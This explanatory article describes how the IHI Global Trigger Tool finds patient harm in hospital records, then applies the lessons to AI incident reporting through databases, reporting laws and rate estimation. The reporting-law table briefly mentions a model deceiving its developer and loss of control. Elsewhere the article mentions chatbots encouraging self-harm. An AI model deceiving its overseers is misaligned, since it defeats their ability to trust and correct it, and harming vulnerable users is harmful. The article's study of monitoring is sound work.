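# The IHI Global Trigger Tool and the active search for AI harms

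## How the Global Trigger Tool finds harm in hospital records

The Global Trigger Tool is a method for measuring how often medical care injures hospital patients. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a not-for-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed it in 2003. Reviewers draw a small random sample of records from patients whose stay has ended, skim each record for clues that care may have gone wrong, and follow up each clue to find out whether the patient was harmed. The method has spread widely. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies that looked for harm in hospital records, and 75 of them had used IHI's tool. Like hospitals, people who monitor AI systems for harm have to choose between waiting for reports and searching records.

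### What staff reports miss

Hospitals have traditionally relied on passive reporting, in which they learn of a harm only when a nurse, doctor or other staff member notices it and fills in an incident report. The law may require the report. When staff can choose whether to report, this is usually called voluntary reporting. The alternative to passive reporting is active search, in which someone looks through records for harms that nobody may have reported.

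Passive reporting misses a harm when nobody recognises it, or when somebody recognises it but doesn't file a report. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) measured both kinds of failure. Its reviewers had already identified harm events in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Investigators then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on those events. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that the reporting systems had captured 14% of the events. According to hospital administrators, staff had not seen another 61% as reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly report but had not reported this time.

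David Classen, a physician who helped to develop the Global Trigger Tool, gives a somewhat different explanation in AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With…David C. Classen, MD, MS* (2012), an interview on a US government patient-safety site. He says lack of time is the most common reason staff don't report harm, and names fear of punishment as another. Those reasons fit the 25% better than the 61%, because even staff who have time and don't fear blame won't report something that does not look like a harm.

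HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals still missed half of the harm events among Medicare patients, often because they defined harm narrowly. This does not establish that the share of events captured rose from the earlier 14% to 50%, because the 2025 figure also counts events that surveillance systems other than incident reporting picked up.

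Many incident reports also describe errors that harmed nobody. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009), the white paper used as the tool's manual, cites research that staff report only 10 to 20% of errors and that 90 to 95% of the reported errors cause no harm. At those rates, a hospital where 1,000 errors occurred would receive 100 to 200 reports, and 5 to 20 of them would involve an injured patient.

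A detection method's sensitivity is the share of true cases of harm that it detects, and its specificity is the share of unharmed cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The inspector general's 14% is in effect the sensitivity of incident reporting, judged against the events that the inspector general's reviewers found. Broader criteria for flagging cases usually raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

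### From ward monitors to a global tool

A trigger is a clue in a patient's record that prompts a reviewer to check whether harm occurred. Classen gives the example of an antidote. If a patient reacts too strongly to a sedative, a doctor may order the drug that reverses it, and that order goes into the record whether or not anyone files a report. The order alone doesn't prove that the patient was harmed, so the reviewer still has to check.

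Griffin and Resar trace the idea to a 1974 article by Hershel Jick, a drug-safety researcher in Boston. Jick's own programme was also an active search for harm, but a much more laborious one. Jick (2008) describes thalidomide as the background to this work in *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects*. Doctors' spontaneous reports exposed that drug only after an estimated 9,000 babies had been born with malformed limbs. From 1966, Jick's group stationed trained nurses on hospital wards to record every drug and every medical event on standard forms. The scheme had covered about 70,000 patients in some 40 hospitals by 1982, and it ended after 15 years because of its cost.

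*Computerized surveillance of adverse drug events in hospital patients* (Classen, Pestotnik and Evans, 1991) describes a computer system that Classen's group used at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. The system checked patients' data for certain drugs, certain laboratory results and sudden orders to stop a medicine, and sent any matches to a clinical pharmacist each day. The early triggers raised many false alarms. Classen told AHRQ PSNet that an order for naloxone, which reverses opioids, often did point to harm, but that a doubling of blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, was a poor guide.

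IHI adapted the method so that hospitals could carry it out by hand, even with paper records. The first version covered only harm from medicines. Griffin and Resar date it to 1999 in one passage and in another attribute it to a working group that IHI formed in May 2000. Versions for intensive care and other areas followed, and in late 2003 the Global Trigger Tool combined them for adult inpatients throughout a hospital. The second edition, in 2009, kept the same procedure but revised the list of triggers, dropping several surgical ones that had found little harm. Hospitals could keep using their existing data because they count adverse events, not triggers. By then hundreds of hospitals were using the tool. A 2011 comparison at three of the better American hospitals found 354 harmful events with the tool and four through voluntary reports.

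### The review, step by step

Every two weeks the hospital draws 10 records at random from its discharged adult patients, including those who died. Each record must be closed, which means staff have finished the discharge summary and coded the diagnoses. The patient must have been a formally admitted inpatient for at least 24 hours. Psychiatric and rehabilitation patients are excluded because the tool has no triggers for them. Because a return to hospital within 30 days is a trigger, reviewers wait for that period to pass. For example, a team working in December reviews patients discharged in October.

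Two reviewers with clinical backgrounds, usually nurses, then each review all 10 records independently. They look for the 53 triggers on the list, which Griffin and Resar arrange in six groups, or modules. Two of the 53 are "other" entries for harms that fit no listed trigger.

| Module | Triggers | Records it applies to | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares | 15 | All | Blood transfusion |
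| Medication | 13 | All | Vitamin K given |
| Surgical | 11 | Patients who had surgery | Return to the operating room |
| Intensive care | 4 | Patients who spent time in intensive care | Readmission to the unit |
| Perinatal | 8 | Mothers | Delivery with instruments |
| Emergency department | 2 | Patients who came through the department | More than six hours there |

Reviewers scan a record for triggers instead of reading it from front to back. They start with the discharge codes and discharge summary, where complications are most likely to appear, then move on to the medicines given, laboratory results, doctors' orders and notes. When reviewers find a trigger, they read only the relevant parts of the record, decide whether the patient was harmed, and go on to the next trigger. Most triggers turn out not to involve harm, but a few, such as an infection caught in hospital, are adverse events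 by definition.

Reviewers also count harms they find without a trigger. Resar, in *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool*, puts these at 20% of all the harm found. Reviewers find some by reading the discharge codes and some, Resar admits, by luck while paging through the chart. For this reason, Resar considers the accuracy of any single trigger less important than whether it is easy to find and quick to judge.

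Each reviewer spends at most 20 minutes on a record, regardless of its length. This limit helps keep the sample random. In early tests, reviewers tended to choose the smaller, easier records, which belong to patients with short stays. A sample weighted towards short stays would probably understate harm, because patients who stay longer are at higher risk. With the limit, even the record of a six-week stay takes no more than 20 minutes, so reviewers have little reason to pass over it.

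As a result, reviewers miss events in long records. Griffin and Resar accept this because the tool is meant to estimate a rate of harm and track it over time. If reviewers miss roughly the same share of events every fortnight, the charted rate is too low but still rises and falls with the actual rate. But if patients begin to stay longer, or a new pair of reviewers works differently, the charted rate could change with no change in care. Griffin and Resar therefore advise hospitals to keep the same team for at least a year, overlap old and new members, and hold monthly meetings to compare judgements.

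After their separate reviews, the two reviewers compare findings and agree on a single list. A reviewer working alone finds about 75% of the adverse events, by Griffin and Resar's estimate, and mostly misses the milder ones. A physician then goes over the agreed list with the reviewers, without rereading the records, and makes the final decision on what counts as an event and how severe it was. The process takes each reviewer about three hours every two weeks and the physician about 30 minutes.

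### One trigger followed through

One of the medication triggers is an international normalized ratio (INR) above 6. The INR is a laboratory measure of how slowly a patient's blood clots. Doctors monitor it in patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, because a value that is too high means the patient is at risk of bleeding.

If a reviewer finds a value of 7 among the laboratory results, they check the notes and orders from around the same time for bleeding, heavy bruising, or a fall in haemoglobin that called for a transfusion. If there is none of this, the value is only a trigger and the reviewer moves on. If the patient bled, the reviewer records an adverse event, describes it briefly, and grades it. The same bleed may well have set off other triggers, such as a dose of vitamin K to restore clotting or a blood transfusion, but it still counts as one event.

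Some users of the tool objected to this rule. They argued that an INR above 6 should count as harm by itself, because nobody intends it and a patient whose blood will hardly clot is already in a bad state. Griffin and Resar reply that a state with the potential for harm is not yet harm, and that some patients at that level are lucky and escape it. They treat low blood sugar the same way, counting a reading below 50 mg/dl only if the patient had symptoms.

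The reply makes sense for a measure of past injury, but as Classen points out, the high INR is the more useful finding for preventing the next one. A reviewer who opens the record two months later can only write down what happened, while a computer that checks records when patients are still on the ward can alert a doctor, who can change the dose before the bleeding starts.

### What counts as harm

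In the Global Trigger Tool, an adverse event is an unintended physical injury that medical care caused or contributed to, and that led to further monitoring, treatment or hospitalization, or to death.

Reviewers count harms rather than errors. Most errors injure nobody, and Griffin and Resar expect clinicians and managers to engage more readily with injuries than with errors. They also hope that focusing on injuries will lead hospitals to redesign how they work instead of blaming individuals. Reviewers judge harm from the patient's point of view, asking "Would you be happy if the event happened to you?" By that test, injuries from care elsewhere also count if they were present when the patient arrived, though they make up fewer than 10% of the total.

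The tool counts harm whether or not anyone could have prevented it. A known complication of an operation counts even if the surgeon warned of it and did everything right. Griffin and Resar include harm that medicine cannot prevent today because it may be "only an innovation away from being preventable", and because changing the definition with every such innovation would make one year's rate useless for comparison with the next. Resar adds that judgements of preventability are very subjective.

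Reviewers exclude harm caused by omissions in care as far as possible. They count a stroke if an anticoagulant caused bleeding in the brain, but not if it happened because nobody treated the patient's high blood pressure, although Griffin and Resar call that a medical catastrophe. The white paper says only that the tool does not measure omissions. Resar explains that a single patient's record almost never contains the data needed to establish an omission, and that the finding is "very accusatory". Reviewers may still count some harm from omissions, because any fall that injures a patient in hospital qualifies, whatever the cause, and Griffin and Resar list too few staff among the possible causes.

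Later users have also been more willing to drop this exclusion than any other. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, note that researchers have recently begun to include omissions, which may raise the number of events they find. The Swedish study *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty* (2019) used an adapted version of the tool that counted omissions as well as acts, and it also defined which events were preventable.

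The white paper's definition of harm excludes psychological harm, and the paper gives no reason for this exclusion. A patient who leaves hospital terrified but physically unhurt is not counted as harmed.

IHI borrowed its severity scale, which runs from A to I, from a US council on medication errors. The first four categories describe errors that did no harm, so IHI left them out. Category E is temporary harm that needed some intervention, F is temporary harm that caused or prolonged a hospital stay, G is permanent harm, H is harm that required an intervention to keep the patient alive, and I is death. Experienced reviewers reserve H for cases where help had to come within about an hour, because otherwise almost any course of antibiotics would qualify. One of IHI's training records concerns a 45-year-old man who had heart-valve surgery. Staff removed his breathing tube while the drugs were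 still acting on him and had to put it back to save his life, which is an H. He also had significant nausea, which is an E.

Most of the disagreement is over category E. One or two bouts of vomiting that respond to treatment are not an adverse event, while nausea that lasts a day or more despite treatment almost always is. Each hospital has to decide for itself how to classify the cases in between. Griffin and Resar concede that such a loose definition will lead some people to doubt the measure.

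### Three ways to state the rate

Hospitals chart the results as a rate, which can be expressed in three ways. In an invented example, a hospital reviews 20 records in one month. The patients spent a total of 96 days in hospital, and the reviewers found 9 adverse events in 7 patients.

- Adverse events per 1,000 patient days: 9 ÷ 96 × 1,000 = 93.75
- Adverse events per 100 admissions: 9 ÷ 20 × 100 = 45
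- Share of admissions with an adverse event: 7 ÷ 20 × 100 = 35%

Griffin and Resar recommend the first measure for tracking harm. It divides the events by the exposure, meaning the amount of care over which harm could occur, so a month with unusually long stays does not look worse merely because patients were there longer. The second is easier to explain to managers, and the third is easiest of all, but the third does not count repeated injuries to the same patient. If the same 7 patients had suffered 7 events instead of 9, the first measure would fall to about 73 and the second to 35, while the third would stay at 35%.

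Rates from samples this small vary widely by chance. If events occur independently, 9 events in 96 patient days are compatible with a true rate from about 43 to 178 per 1,000 patient days. Griffin and Resar therefore tell hospitals to wait for 12 fortnightly samples before drawing conclusions, and report that experienced users prefer 24.

Hospitals that used the tool typically found about 90 events per 1,000 patient days and 40 per 100 admissions, with harm in 30 to 35% of admissions. Later results vary widely. Eggenschwiler and colleagues pooled 54 studies and found 30 events per 100 admissions, but calculated that a further study could plausibly find anywhere from about 5 to 165. Patients, reviewers and the rules reviewers apply differ between hospitals. Griffin and Resar advise against using the tool to compare hospitals, and recommend it only for following a single hospital over time.

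Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St. Louis used the tool to track harm over time. Its rate fell from over 90 events per 1,000 patient days in 2004 to 29.1 in 2005, 22.0 in 2006 and 20.5 in 2007. The hospital credits the tool with showing where to direct its safety work. The same clinicians reviewed the records throughout, so a change of reviewers is unlikely to explain the drop. However, there was no comparison hospital, and the two-thirds drop in the first year could partly reflect reviewers becoming stricter about what counted as an event. In 2008 the rate rose to 31, which the hospital traced to a change in events that had happened before patients were admitted.

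## What the 2011 hospital comparison showed

Missouri Baptist's figures come from a single method, so they can't show how much harm the hospital would have found with others. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared several methods on the same patients at three large American hospitals.

The researchers took a random sample of 795 adults who had spent more than 24 hours in hospital in October 2004, and looked for harm in three ways. The same six reviewers, four non-physicians and two physicians, applied the Global Trigger Tool to the records from all three hospitals. The researchers also checked each hospital's voluntary reporting system, and ran the Patient Safety Indicators, a measure from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) that detects possible harm automatically from discharge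 codes.

All three were teaching hospitals with between 550 and 1,000 beds. The researchers chose them for their strong safety programmes. Each had outside funding for safety research, in-house work on detecting incidents, and some public recognition for its efforts. If voluntary reporting worked well anywhere, one would expect it to work well at these hospitals.

### Ten times, or 88 times

The trigger tool found 354 adverse events, the Indicators found 35, and the reporting systems found 4. At least one event occurred in 33.2% of admissions, ranging from 29% to 36% across the hospitals. Medicines accounted for 150 of the events, surgery and other procedures for 109, infections caught in hospital for 72, and falls for 3.

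| Severity | Trigger tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Staff reports | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: temporary harm needing intervention | 204 | 23 | 0 | 227 |
| F: temporary harm causing or prolonging a stay | 124 | 7 | 2 | 133 |
| G: permanent harm | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| H: intervention needed to sustain life | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| I: death | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 354 | 35 | 4 | 393 |

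The "ten times" in the title compares the tool with the Indicators (354 ÷ 35 ≈ 10). The ratio of the tool's count to staff reports is about 88, but it is based on only four reports, and four more would have halved it. A safer summary is that staff reported about 1% of the events.

Classen and colleagues write in their abstract that the tool found at least ten times more "confirmed, serious events" than the other methods. This is true only if "serious" includes temporary harm. In the three worst categories, the tool found 26 events, about 5 times as many as the Indicators (5) and 13 times as many as staff reports (2). Most of the tool's advantage comes from category E, which accounts for 204 of its 354 events and is where reviewers disagree most.

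The researchers also conclude that neither of the two usual methods was better at finding severe harm than mild harm. This seems fair for staff reports, which included none of the 22 events in categories H and I. It is less clear for the Indicators, which found half of the events in category I but only a tenth of those in category E. Category I had only eight events, though, so it would be unwise to draw a conclusion either way from this difference.

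### The accuracy check at one hospital

To find what all the methods missed, a physician-led local team at one of the three hospitals, called hospital A in the article, reviewed the study patients' complete hospital records, their clinical, financial and administrative data, and their longer health histories. The researchers treated the result as the truth and scored each method against it. They also added a fourth method, the Utah/Missouri classification, which uses discharge codes as the Indicators do, but many more of them.

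| Method at hospital A | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri classification | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Staff reports | 0% | 100% |

The perfect specificity of staff reports is uninformative because they flagged no patients at all. The sensitivities are also somewhat inflated because they count patients instead of events, so a method that finds only one of a patient's three injuries scores the same as one that finds all three. A year later, Classen gave AHRQ PSNet different figures, with a sensitivity of 93.1% for the tool and about 39% for the Utah/Missouri classification, and did not explain the difference.

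Classen and colleagues are right to say only that the fuller review "may be a proxy for a gold standard", because the local team had more documents than the tool's reviewers but still relied on documents. If a patient fell ill from a drug and nobody recorded it, both reviews would miss it, and the tool's measured sensitivity would not fall. The researchers note that studies that observe care directly find more harm than studies of records. The tool's sensitivity to all harm is therefore probably lower than 94.9%, by an unknown amount.

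### Did two methods ever find the same event?

The three counts add up to exactly 393, the number that the article gives for all methods combined. They also add up in every row of the severity table. If two methods had found the same event and the researchers had counted it once, the total would be smaller than the sum. So either no event turned up twice, or the researchers counted some events more than once. (A table that credited each event to one method only would add up too, but the article states plainly that the reporting systems detected four events.)

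If no two methods found the same event, the trigger tool missed all 35 events that the Indicators found, including four in the category for deaths. That would be odd, because the Indicators use discharge codes, and the tool's reviewers are supposed to read those codes first.

The death figures also hint at double counting. By the article's percentages, about 9 of the 795 patients died and about 6 of those had an adverse event, yet category I contains 8 events, so at least one patient who died seems to account for more than one event. This doesn't prove double counting, since two separate complications can contribute to one death. At hospital A, the sensitivities of the tool and the Indicators add up to 100.7%, so both must have flagged at least one of the same patients, though perhaps for different injuries. With the 93.1% that Classen gave later, the sum falls below 100% and no longer implies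 any overlap.

The article's rates imply two different totals. The rate of 49 events per 100 admissions gives about 390 events for 795 admissions, which is consistent with the combined total of 393. The rate of 91 events per 1,000 patient days, with an average stay of 4.8 days, gives about 350, which is consistent with the 354 events the tool found alone.

Later accounts of the study also conflict. Classen told AHRQ PSNet that the Indicators and staff reports together missed 90% of the events, which is correct if they found 39 separate events out of 393. An AHRQ account instead describes the 393 as the events "detected by expert chart review" and says the tool found 354 of them. But the full expert review took place at only one hospital, and the 2011 article describes the 393 as the total found by the three methods combined.

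Possible duplicates in the total of 393 events barely affect the share found by staff reports. Their four events are 1.0% of 393, and would be 1.1% of 354 if the tool had found everything the other methods did. Duplicates matter more for the tool's share, which the article gives as 90.1%. Because that percentage is based on a sum that may include duplicates, it should not be quoted as the tool's sensitivity.

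### Who took part, and who did the counting

Besides having unusual safety programmes, the three hospitals were all specialised referral centres, which tend to treat more complicated cases. The researchers accept that an average hospital might have either more harm or less.

The study found adverse events in 33.2% of admissions, while earlier record reviews in New York, Utah and Colorado had found them in roughly 3 to 4%. Classen and colleagues attribute part of that gap to their broad definition of harm, which required neither preventability nor major disability, and part to sicker patients, so the two figures don't show a tenfold rise in harm. The study also judged the other methods by this definition, although staff who had been told to report serious incidents were not trying to record every drug reaction that needed treatment.

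All ten authors had some affiliation with IHI, which paid for part of the study. Resar and Griffin had written the tool's manual, and Classen worked for a health technology company. These ties make it more valuable for people with less at stake to repeat the study, though they are no reason to think the counts are wrong.

### How well reviewers agree

The 94.9% also applies to only one experienced team. In *Performance Characteristics of a Methodology to Quantify Adverse Events over Time*, Sharek, Parry and colleagues tested how the tool performs with other reviewers by giving the same records to two sets of them. They used 10 records per quarter from each of 10 North Carolina hospitals, covering 2002 to 2007. One set of reviewers worked at the hospitals, and a contract research firm hired the other. Experienced users of the tool then reviewed a tenth of the records as a check.

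Measured against the experienced users' reviews, the hospital teams had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 94%, and the outside teams had 34% and 93%. If 300 of 1,000 patients suffered harm and these percentages applied to patients, the hospital team would correctly flag 147 of the 300 and wrongly flag 42 of the other 700, and would report a harm rate of 18.9%. The outside team would flag 102 correctly and 49 wrongly, and would report 15.1%. Both rates would be far below the true 30%, and they would differ even though the patients were the same.

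Sharek and colleagues also measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 for whether an event had occurred, how many there were and how severe they were. Sharek and colleagues judged this good enough for tracking local and national rates, which seems reasonable for a hospital that keeps the same reviewers. Several of these authors, too, worked for IHI.

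Most other results show better agreement between reviewers. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review in which reviewers agreed on 83 to 94% of judgements, with a mean kappa of 0.65. The percentages look more impressive than the kappa because most patients have no adverse event, so two reviewers often agree by chance.

Training together appears to help. In *Automated Fall Detection Algorithm With Global Trigger Tool*, two nurses practised on 15 charts, discussed five of them with a physician, and went on to reach a kappa of 0.96 on the number of adverse events. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* reports a kappa of only 0.24 between different raters, though it used a different procedure that combined triggers with a full reading of the chart. When the original pair of experts repeated their review of 25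 patients after a year, their kappa was 0.74. They again found all ten events linked to triggers, but their findings from reading alone changed slightly. This is some evidence that triggers make a review easier to repeat, though it comes from very few patients.

Because the results depend so much on the reviewers, hospitals can be compared reliably only if the same people review all of them. Classen and colleagues used the same reviewers for their three hospitals, which fell within a fairly narrow range of 89 to 106 events per 1,000 patient days. Hospitals that use their own staff have different reviewers, so their rates can't be reliably compared. Classen also agreed in the AHRQ PSNet interview that a hospital with better electronic records might detect more harm and so look worse than a less attentive one.

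### What the inspector general found later

The Estonian study also cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reporting found about 4% of the events that trigger-based review found. The most useful repetition comes from the inspector general's office, which has no stake in selling or promoting the tool. Classen and colleagues note, however, that the office used the tool in its first national study.

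Reviewers for HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) searched the records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. A quarter of the patients had suffered harm, and 12% had suffered more serious harm, such as permanent injury or a longer stay. In October 2008, 27% had suffered harm, but according to the report, the two years should not be compared directly because the methods and the Medicare population had changed.

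The office then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured the 299 events behind these figures. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), hospitals gave answers about 266 of the events and had captured 94 of those, or 35%. They had not captured 49%, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the remaining 16% were unclear.

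The inspector general compares the 49% of events that hospitals missed in the newer study with the 86% missed in its 2012 report and sees a sign of improvement, although the older figure covered only incident reporting. Of the 94 events captured in the newer study, hospitals had flagged 54% through medical record review and 40% through real-time monitoring. This is rather good evidence that hospitals find more events when they search, but only weak evidence that staff report more than they used to.

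Why did they miss the rest? TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the explanations that hospital staff offered:

- They did not consider the event to be harm (46% of missed events).
- They could not tell it apart from the patient's underlying disease (20%).
- Capturing such events was not standard practice (16%).
- The system should have captured it (8%).
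- The harm appeared after discharge (4%).

Staff conceded a clear lapse in only 8% of cases. Much of the rest reflects disagreement about what counts as harm. The inspector general's definition, quoted in BenefitsPRO (2025), covers any undesirable outcome of care not caused by the underlying disease, "including the failure to provide needed care". Hospital staff often saw the same events as known complications or side effects. They may have known that a patient was bleeding and treated it promptly, but filed no report. The hospital then has no count of such bleeds, even though staff noticed each one.

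Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, which agrees with what Classen and colleagues concluded about staff reports. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events, compared with 46% at other hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. All three hospitals in the 2011 study were teaching hospitals, so their reporting may have been worse than average despite the awards.

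Federal programmes or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, but hospitals reported only 5. States never received reports of two events that contributed to patients' deaths. One of those patients had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. The trigger tool would probably have excluded that event too, because a delay in treatment is an omission.

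Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information, and made safety improvements after 11. HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on a common classification of harm, but its tracker lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

### Automating the review

A hospital that samples 20 records a month leaves nearly all its patients' records unreviewed, and the obvious remedy is to search them with software. In the 2025 figures, automated real-time monitoring flagged 40% of the 94 captured events, or about one in seven of all the events for which hospitals gave answers. Those events date from 2018, so newer systems may do better.

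Software that relies on discharge codes is cheap to run, but it misses harmed patients and flags unharmed ones. At the rates measured at hospital A, the Utah/Missouri classification would find about 47 of 100 harmed patients and wrongly flag about 20 of 200 unharmed patients. Hospitals could use it to choose which records a person should read, but it would give a poor estimate of the rate of harm.

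Automating the triggers themselves keeps more of the original method. The computer looks for triggers in every patient's record, and a person checks what it finds. Classen and colleagues mention that one health system had done this by 2011, and a year later Classen told AHRQ PSNet that trials had shown it could work in the record systems of all the leading vendors. At LDS Hospital, which had about 600 beds, pharmacists needed about three hours a day to review all the medication alerts. That is about 42 hours a fortnight, compared with roughly six and a half hours for a manual review of 10 records, but it covers the whole hospital while the patients are still there. Classen says that a 1998 study there prevented 70% of adverse drug events, when other work had estimated that 30 to 40% were preventable.

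In 2012, before language models could read a doctor's free-text notes, Classen did not expect software to replace the human check, "probably not in our lifetimes". A model that replaced the reviewer would still have to be scored against some standard. If that standard is a single ordinary review team, the results from North Carolina suggest that the team could miss half the harm, and a model that correctly found the other half would appear to be raising false alarms.

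## How AI incidents are reported, and the case for searching

Hospitals that use the Global Trigger Tool search records they already hold. Nobody holds comparable records for all AI systems, and most public knowledge of AI harm comes from the news. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses.

### Databases built from news stories

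Researchers who count AI incidents rely mostly on three public collections. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, accepts news reports that people submit, and its editors decide what to include. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) works in much the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that crawls the web for news stories about AI harm, but it finds a harm only after somebody has noticed it and a journalist has written about it. All three collections therefore depend on passive reporting.

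The number of incidents found depends heavily on which database is used. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so the two smaller figures may understate what those databases held. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions also differ, since the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accept events that only might have caused harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

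According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They are also slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 self-driving-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2014 to early 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days.

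Compulsory reporting usually produces far more cases. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, note that the US road-safety regulator investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After it ordered companies to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in about two years. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for investigations and the second is for reports, and cars with these systems were becoming more common.

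### What the laws require

Some laws now require AI companies to report the worst events. Most of the terms below come from Sidhu and colleagues and, for general-purpose models, from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days |
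| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or stolen model weights leading to death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | As in California | 72 hours |

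It is unclear whether Article 73 applies yet to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and policing. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the same dates and includes monitoring and incident reporting among those obligations. But a policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*, lists both duties as applicable from 2 August 2026. The tracker may reflect the old timetable, because the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice from before the delay, also gave August 2026. The postponement does not cover the separate duty on general-purpose models.

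According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law is already in force and New York's applies from 2027. A 2023 Chinese regulation also requires companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Mengesha and colleagues overlook this regulation when they say that only the two states and the EU require AI incident reports.

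All these rules require companies to report harms they know about, but not to look for others. Under *Article 73*, a provider must report once it has established that its system caused a serious incident, or that this is reasonably likely. A provider that never examines its logs will seldom establish either.

Article 72 of the EU act, which has the same uncertain start date, comes closest to a duty to search for harms. It requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform, according to the copy of the article on SpringLex (2024), a legislation website. The stated purpose is to check that the system still complies with the act, which a provider could probably do without estimating how many people its system had harmed.

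An EU code of practice calls for similar monitoring of general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither Article 72 nor the code specifies how to analyse the data, and they describe no comparable duty in the California or New York laws. The EU could still make Article 72 more demanding. The amended act requires the Commission to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and the template could include a review of randomly chosen records.

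### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports in a year depends on three factors:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that somebody reports

Exposure here means the amount of use, the equivalent of patient days in a hospital. Suppose that people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that one in 10,000 of them does harm, and that 1% of the harms reach a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 10 reports. The next year people hold 20 million conversations and nothing else changes, so there are 2,000 harms and 20 reports. Reports have doubled, although each conversation is as safe as before. They would also have doubled if use had stayed the same and journalists had covered 2% of the harms instead of 1%.

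Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for conversations in which an AI system had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, after a US user sought support. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because some entries cover many cases, the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries describe individual people and three describe safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, which are composite entries. One of them draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase mostly reflects what organisations chose to publish, and is poor evidence that chatbots became more dangerous.

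They propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. If harm grows faster than use, harm per use is rising. When the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no answer. The comparison works only if the share of harms that people report stays roughly constant, and a few well-publicised lawsuits could change that share within months.

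### Harms that never become an incident

Some AI harms build up over months, unlike a bleed in hospital, which happens on a particular day. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes an eight-criterion test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tries it on ten cases. The test worked well for sudden, severe events such as an AI-assisted cyberattack. It worked less well for psychological harm from chatbots, because nobody can tell whether the person would have come to harm without a particular exchange. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions", meaning that they continue at low severity across a large population, with no clear beginning or end and no single event to report.

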